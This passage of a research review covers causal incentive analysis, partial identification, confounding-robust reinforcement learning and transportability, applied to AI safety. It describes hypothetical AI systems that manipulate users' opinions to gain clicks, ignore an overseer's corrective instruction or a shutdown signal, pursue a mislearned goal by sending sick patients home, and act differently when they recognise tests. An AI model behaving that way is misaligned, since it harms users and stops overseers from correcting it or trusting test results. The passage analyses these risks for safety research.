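Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. With the same numbers, calm posts now score 0.5 and inflammatory posts 0.4, so the system shows calm posts. Her later opinions no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to change them. But the model must predict what the original user would click on. If it were trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already angered, the reward would include the effects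 of manipulation.

Even a correctly redesigned system can influence the user as a side effect. If the calm user had slightly preferred inflammatory posts from the start, the system would show her those posts and make her angry. It would still have no instrumental control incentive, because her anger would not increase its reward.

### How the two lines of work connect

Both lines of work combine an SCM with decisions and a reward, and draw conclusions that hold for every SCM compatible with a diagram. A POMIS is best in at least one such model, and a diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one. So both tests are most reliable when they rule out an intervention set or an incentive. For example, manipulating opinions can increase clicks only if the diagram has a path from posts through opinions to clicks, and even with that path it may not.

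In the first coin example, the search for the best intervention ends with setting X₁ = 1 and leaving X₂ alone. Incentive analysis adds that an agent controlling X₁ has an instrumental control incentive on X₂, since all of X₁'s effect on the reward passes through it. The agent can therefore be trying to change X₂ even though it doesn't set it directly. If X₂ were a voter's opinion, the POMIS procedure would recommend the same action without showing that it works by changing that opinion. Bareinboim and colleagues cite harmful side effects as a reason to control fewer variables, but their criterion is based only on reward.

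Value of control looks closest to the POMIS question, but under its definition extra control can never hurt. The agent chooses a new function for X that may use everything X normally depends on, including hidden causes, so it could always keep the old function. In the coin example, however, the agent can only set X₂ to a constant, so it loses the information about U when it takes control. Value of control therefore measures the benefit of ideal control, which can be much more than an actual agent could gain.

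The strongest direct link between the two lines is a shared theorem. Everitt and colleagues note that two 2020 papers from Bareinboim's group, one of them on mixed policies, independently proved that the graphical test for value of information is complete for a single decision. A complete test identifies every observation that can be shown to be useless from the diagram alone.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study the harder case of several decisions. They call a problem insoluble if a later decision lacks relevant information that was available to an earlier one. In their simplest example, the first decision-maker sees a coin, the second sees only the first's action, and the reward is 1 if the second action matches the coin. The first can copy the coin and the second can copy the first, which guarantees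 a reward of 1. If the second couldn't see the first action, the expected reward would be at most 0.5.

Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 test for useless observations applies to such problems, but it is unclear whether it finds every useless observation. One of its conditions is, roughly, that the actions and the remaining observations already contain everything that the choice of policy could reveal about the outcome. Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in the following sense. Suppose every decision can affect the reward, every observation adds some information about it, and the condition fails throughout the diagram. Then, for each observation, there is a compatible SCM in which losing that observation lowers the reward the agent can achieve. They do not show that the test's other conditions are necessary.

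The main obstacle is that one decision can carry information to another. In one example, two other decisions jointly encode a value, and the agent can recover it at the decision of interest by comparing them, so it no longer needs to observe the value directly. This matters for safety as well as for the proof, because if a designer hides a variable from one part of a system, another part may still pass it on.

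Carey and colleagues give the example of a human overseer's corrective instruction. If the instruction doesn't reach any observation the agent needs for optimal performance, some optimal policy ignores it. A better test would identify more designs with this flaw before anyone builds them.

Lee's part in this work shows that the two lines of research can share mathematics, but the program has not addressed the safety questions. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues mention influence diagrams as a planning method. They do not mention incentive analysis in the outline or conclusion, and they cite no work led by Everitt or Carey.

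Both approaches need a known diagram. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for incentive analysis, because designers choose many of the relationships when they specify an agent's inputs and objective. This is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but the arrow from posts to opinions depends on how people respond to posts, which designers have to discover. Even a correct diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a negligible influence on opinions looks the same as a large one.

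Both also take the reward as given. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends minimal intervention sets to several rewards at once, but someone still has to specify those rewards. If training reinforces something other than the stated reward, the analysis does not describe the trained agent.

The incentive concepts describe optimal policies, but trained systems are rarely optimal. A system may ignore a shutdown signal that every optimal policy would respond to, or keep a manipulative habit from earlier training after its designers have removed the reward for it. Incentive analysis can show that a design rewards manipulation, which is a good reason to change the design, but it can't guarantee that a particular system won't manipulate anyone.

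## Can an agent trust what it learned from other data or in another environment?

A hospital choosing between two treatments may have years of records from physicians who never wrote down their reasons. Because hidden causes influenced the physicians' choices, the hospital can't determine from the records how well each treatment works, but it can use them to narrow the range of possible effects.

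Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. If everyone received x, the average reward would combine the people who received x anyway with those who did not:

E[Y | do(x)] = P(x) E[Y | x] + (1 − P(x)) E[Y_x | X ≠ x].

The records supply everything except the last average, which is what x would have done for people who received something else. That average could be anything from 0 to 1, so

P(x) E[Y | x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) E[Y | x] + 1 − P(x).

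Deriving such a range is called partial identification. For either machine in the greedy casino, P(x) is 0.5 and E[Y | x] is 0.15, so the range runs from 0.075 to 0.575, which includes the true value of 0.30. The range is always 1 − P(x) wide, so more records of the same kind do not narrow it.

### Starting an experiment with someone else's records

Zhang and Bareinboim began using these bounds to speed up online learning in 2017. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the method as a modified version of the bandit algorithm UCB that limits each arm's score to the range the records allow. If the top of an arm's range is below the true reward of the best arm, the algorithm soon stops playing that arm.

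They tested this on the clinic from the first section, with 5,000 patient records. When treatment 1 lowers the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.1, the records limit its true rate to between 0.1 and 0.3. This range rules out treatment 1, and the algorithm settles on treatment 0 almost at once. When treatment 1 lowers the rate only to 0.3, the range is 0.3 to 0.5, which doesn't rule it out, so the algorithm does about as well as ordinary UCB.

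Treating the records as if they came from an experiment is much worse. About 1,000 of the 5,000 patients received treatment 0, and none of them recovered. An algorithm that pools those failures with its own results needs thousands of rounds to outweigh them, and in the simulation the bias lasted nearly all of the 10,000 rounds.

The method's regret guarantee is never worse than that of UCB without records, provided the records are plentiful enough to give accurate bounds and describe the environment in which the agent now acts. If they come from a different hospital, the method can fail permanently. Suppose the old records cap a treatment's cure rate at 30%, but at the new hospital it cures 60% of patients and the alternative cures 40%. The algorithm applies the cap regardless of the results it observes, so it would keep choosing the worse treatment.

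### Learning from a demonstrator who sees more

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) applied the lower bound to Atari games. A trained demonstrator played with the full screen visible, while the learner watched with part of it masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator tended to aim at the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots looked better to the learner than they were.

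Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action. For action x in state s, it estimates a lower bound:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) [r + γV(s′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) [a + γV(worst state)].

Here r is the average recorded reward, V(s′) is the average value of the states that followed, γ is the discount on later rewards, and a is the lowest possible reward. The algorithm uses the recorded outcome when the demonstrator took action x, and assumes the worst possible outcome when the demonstrator did something else.

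Li and colleagues call a policy "safe" if it is the best one for the worst environment compatible with the records, but it can be the wrong policy for the actual environment. In the original clinic, the lower bounds are 0 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1, so the safe choice is treatment 1, although treatment 0 cures more patients. The guarantee protects against a disaster but doesn't promise an improvement over the demonstrator, because the guaranteed reward can't exceed the demonstrator's average. The calculation counts only part of what the demonstrator earned and assumes the worst case for the rest.

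The results were much better than the guarantee. Li and colleagues trained each agent for one million steps on twelve games and scored it on a scale where random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 and beat the demonstrator in seven games. An ordinary DQN averaged 0.10 when it learned from the same demonstrations and 0.13 when it played the masked games itself.

They created the confounding by masking some of the parts of the screen that most influenced the demonstrator, which helps to explain this. In Pong, they judged the masked areas unnecessary for winning because the computer opponent follows a fixed strategy. So the test shows that the method can find a good policy when the visible part of the screen is enough for one. The DQN that played for itself also began to improve after about three million steps, so part of the advantage is speed. The main comparison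 includes no agent that simply imitates the demonstrator, which matters because the lower bound already favors actions that the demonstrator took often.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, moved to simulated robots and created confounding by hiding measurements such as a joint angle or a velocity from the learner. They used an upper bound on each state's value to give the learner extra rewards for reaching promising states. The form of these rewards leaves the best policy unchanged even if the bound is inaccurate, which is useful because the practical algorithm approximates several parts of the bound.

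Across 18 combinations of robot task and missing measurements, the causal method beat the basic learner, which is the same learner without extra rewards, in 15, sometimes by very little. The causal method had the best result in eight, and an agent with memory did best in five, some by a wide margin. With four velocities missing from a hopping robot, the agent with memory scored 3,468, against 1,442 for the causal method and 372 for the basic learner. A likely reason is that an agent can work out a velocity by remembering successive positions. Memory may therefore be a better remedy than a causal bound when the missing information can be worked out from the agent's history. But memory was unreliable on the other tasks, and its median score was below the basic learner's.

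Li and colleagues extend their conclusions to language models, arguing that people's ratings of chatbot answers depend on hidden factors such as emotion and culture, and that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance." This is plausible, but their experiments included no language models and did not vary the amount of data.

### When the environment changes

So far the records and the agent have shared one environment. Transportability theory deals with applying conclusions from one environment in another. Its main tool is the selection diagram, a causal diagram with an extra node S that points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two environments. A missing arrow from S to a variable represents the strong assumption that the variable's function and the distribution of its background causes are the same in both environments.

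Here is an invented example. Treatment A succeeds for 90% of young patients and 30% of old ones, while treatment B succeeds for 60% of both. A trial at a hospital where 70% of patients are young finds:

- A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72
- B: 0.60

At a second hospital, only 20% of patients are young. If age is the only thing that differs, the success rates there are:

- A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42
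- B: 0.60

The trial was sound, but its winner is the wrong choice for the second hospital. The calculation uses the transport formula, in which the star marks the new environment:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over z.

Two conditions justify it. First, the action must not affect Z, so the agent can use the ordinary distribution of Z in the new environment. Second, once the agent has set x and knows z, no remaining difference between the environments may affect Y. In the diagram, this means Z must block every path from S to Y after the arrows into X are deleted. Age meets both conditions. Blood pressure measured after treatment would violate the first, and a difference in nursing quality would violate the second.

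A policy that can use the patient's age avoids the problem. Giving A to the young and B to the old is best at both hospitals, with success rates of 81% and 66%. The formula is needed to predict those rates, but not to choose the policy.

It is tempting to conclude that an agent should rely only on the causes of an outcome, since these seem most likely to hold elsewhere. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a counterexample with three ways of predicting an outcome:

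| Information used | Error in first training environment | Error in second training environment | Error in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its causes and an unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Its causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One of its effects | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The clue in the first row reveals a hidden cause during training but becomes random noise in the new environment. The effect in the last row predicts well everywhere because the mechanism that produces it stays nearly as informative. How well a predictor transfers therefore depends on which mechanisms change, and choosing by training error alone would have selected the worst predictor for the new environment.

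The diagram and data often do not give a single answer. Jalaldoust and colleagues then look for the largest error the predictor could make in any new environment consistent with both. Their method builds a model of each environment, forces the models to share every mechanism the diagram marks as unchanged, and varies the rest to make the error as large as possible. A second algorithm searches for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error.

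Such a range can widen quickly, as in the hospital example. Suppose a quarter of the second hospital's patients take a drug that nobody took in the trial, and its interaction with A and B is unknown. These patients have the same mix of ages as the others. A's success rate is then between 0.315 and 0.565, and B's is between 0.45 and 0.70. B has the better worst case, but the ranges overlap, so A could still be the better treatment.

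This work is closer to the problem of safe deployment than anything else in the program. Yet the 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues, the fullest statement of the program, leaves it out, even though it says its conclusion will discuss transportability.

### What must a robust agent have learned?

Transportability theory describes what an agent can do with causal knowledge it already has. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result in the opposite direction: an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

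In their theorem, regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls below that of the best policy in the changed environment. If the agent has zero regret under every change in the set, its choices are enough to identify the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, its choices identify an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret. The only exceptions require finely tuned probabilities.

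The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. In the hospital example, an observer could vary the share of young patients and see the agent switch from B to A at 50%. The switch shows that A's advantage among the young exactly equals its disadvantage among the old. From enough such switches, across enough variables, the observer can work out the whole model.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

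- The changes cover every relevant environmental variable, including those the agent cannot observe, and mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The utility function is known and stays the same.
- The best decision depends on the environment.
- The decision affects utility directly, without first changing the environment.

The second assumption is harmless, because an agent needs everything to handle an unannounced change that it would need for an announced one. The last is more restrictive, since it allows a doctor who ranks patients by risk but excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change later states. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, makes this extension: *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world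 models even under mediation*.

"Learned a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The agent need not store a diagram that an engineer could find and read. The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model will do badly under at least some of the changes, but it doesn't show that any training method produces a robust agent.

### Competence and goals

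Richens and Everitt hold the agent's goal fixed, so their theorem concerns only how well the agent performs in a new environment, not whether it pursues the right goal there. They also prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies for any goal defined on the same variables. For example, a hospital's agent could use the same model equally well to cure patients or to discharge them quickly.

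Such an agent could look safe in training. Suppose patients at the first hospital leave only when they recover, so fast discharge and fast recovery go together. At the second, staff will discharge anyone the agent recommends. An agent that had wrongly learned to pursue fast discharge could use a good causal model to predict this, and would send sick patients home, so better generalization would make it more harmful. The incentive analysis in the previous section could flag a reward for discharge that designers had written, but not a goal the agent had picked up by accident.

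In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study whether an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume a favorable case in which the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own model of the world, and its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. The observer sees those decisions and their results.

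Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. The system then moves to patients who all have high blood pressure because of a second drug. Bellot and colleagues describe two models the system might have learned, both of which match the training data perfectly. Under the first model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for only 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

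When the system has no other information about the patient, the test for ruling out a decision uses the same bounds that were applied to the hospital records at the start of this section. High blood pressure with success occurred in 40% of cases under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. The remaining 60% of patients had normal blood pressure, so we don't know what their results would have been if it were high. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed between 40% and 100% of the time, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its whole range lies below the other's, so the observer can't rule out either one here. Predictions improve if the new situation was common in training or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments.

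Two further results show more serious limits on safety testing. If the agent learns that a mechanism has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much training behavior is on record. The same is true if the agent may have adopted a substitute goal with no known relation to the intended one, so getting any bound requires some assumption about that relation. These limits apply to what an observer can infer from training behavior alone. Evidence about the agent's internal workings or tests in the new environment could narrow the possibilities.

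### Can anyone list what might change?

The obvious objection is that nobody can draw the causal diagram for the environment of an agent built on a large language model. Such an agent may read email, browse the web and run software, which involves dealing with people, companies and other programs. No one can list all the relevant variables or mark the mechanisms that will differ next month.

The objection is largely right. Every guarantee in transportability theory depends on the arrows missing from S, and Bellot and colleagues show that an unspecified change leaves an agent's behavior unconstrained. A more powerful algorithm would not fix this, because the problem is a lack of knowledge about the world.

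Richens and Everitt suggest that if a capable agent must have learned a causal model, people could extract the model from the agent instead of writing it themselves. But their procedure requires an observer to apply known changes to every relevant variable and watch how the agent responds, so it still requires a list of those variables. They tested it on simulated problems with two hidden binary variables, which are much simpler than what an agent would face on the internet.

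An agent may still succeed without a guarantee. Richens and Everitt note that deep learning systems can exploit regularities that causal diagrams do not express, and that these may be enough in many practical tasks. But without a guarantee, developers have to rely on testing, and they have less assurance about situations the tests did not cover.

The methods are more useful for narrow deployments. Suppose a customer-service agent mishandles 1% of routine requests and 10% of disputes. If disputes rise from 5% to 40% of requests in a new market, the transport formula predicts that the agent's error rate will rise from 1.45% to 4.6%. A company could measure the real numbers before launch. The prediction is reliable only if disputes in the new market are as hard as the old ones and the agent behaves the same way in deployment as it did under test. If the agent recognizes tests and acts differently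 in them, its policy is one of the mechanisms that change, so S needs an arrow to the agent's decision.
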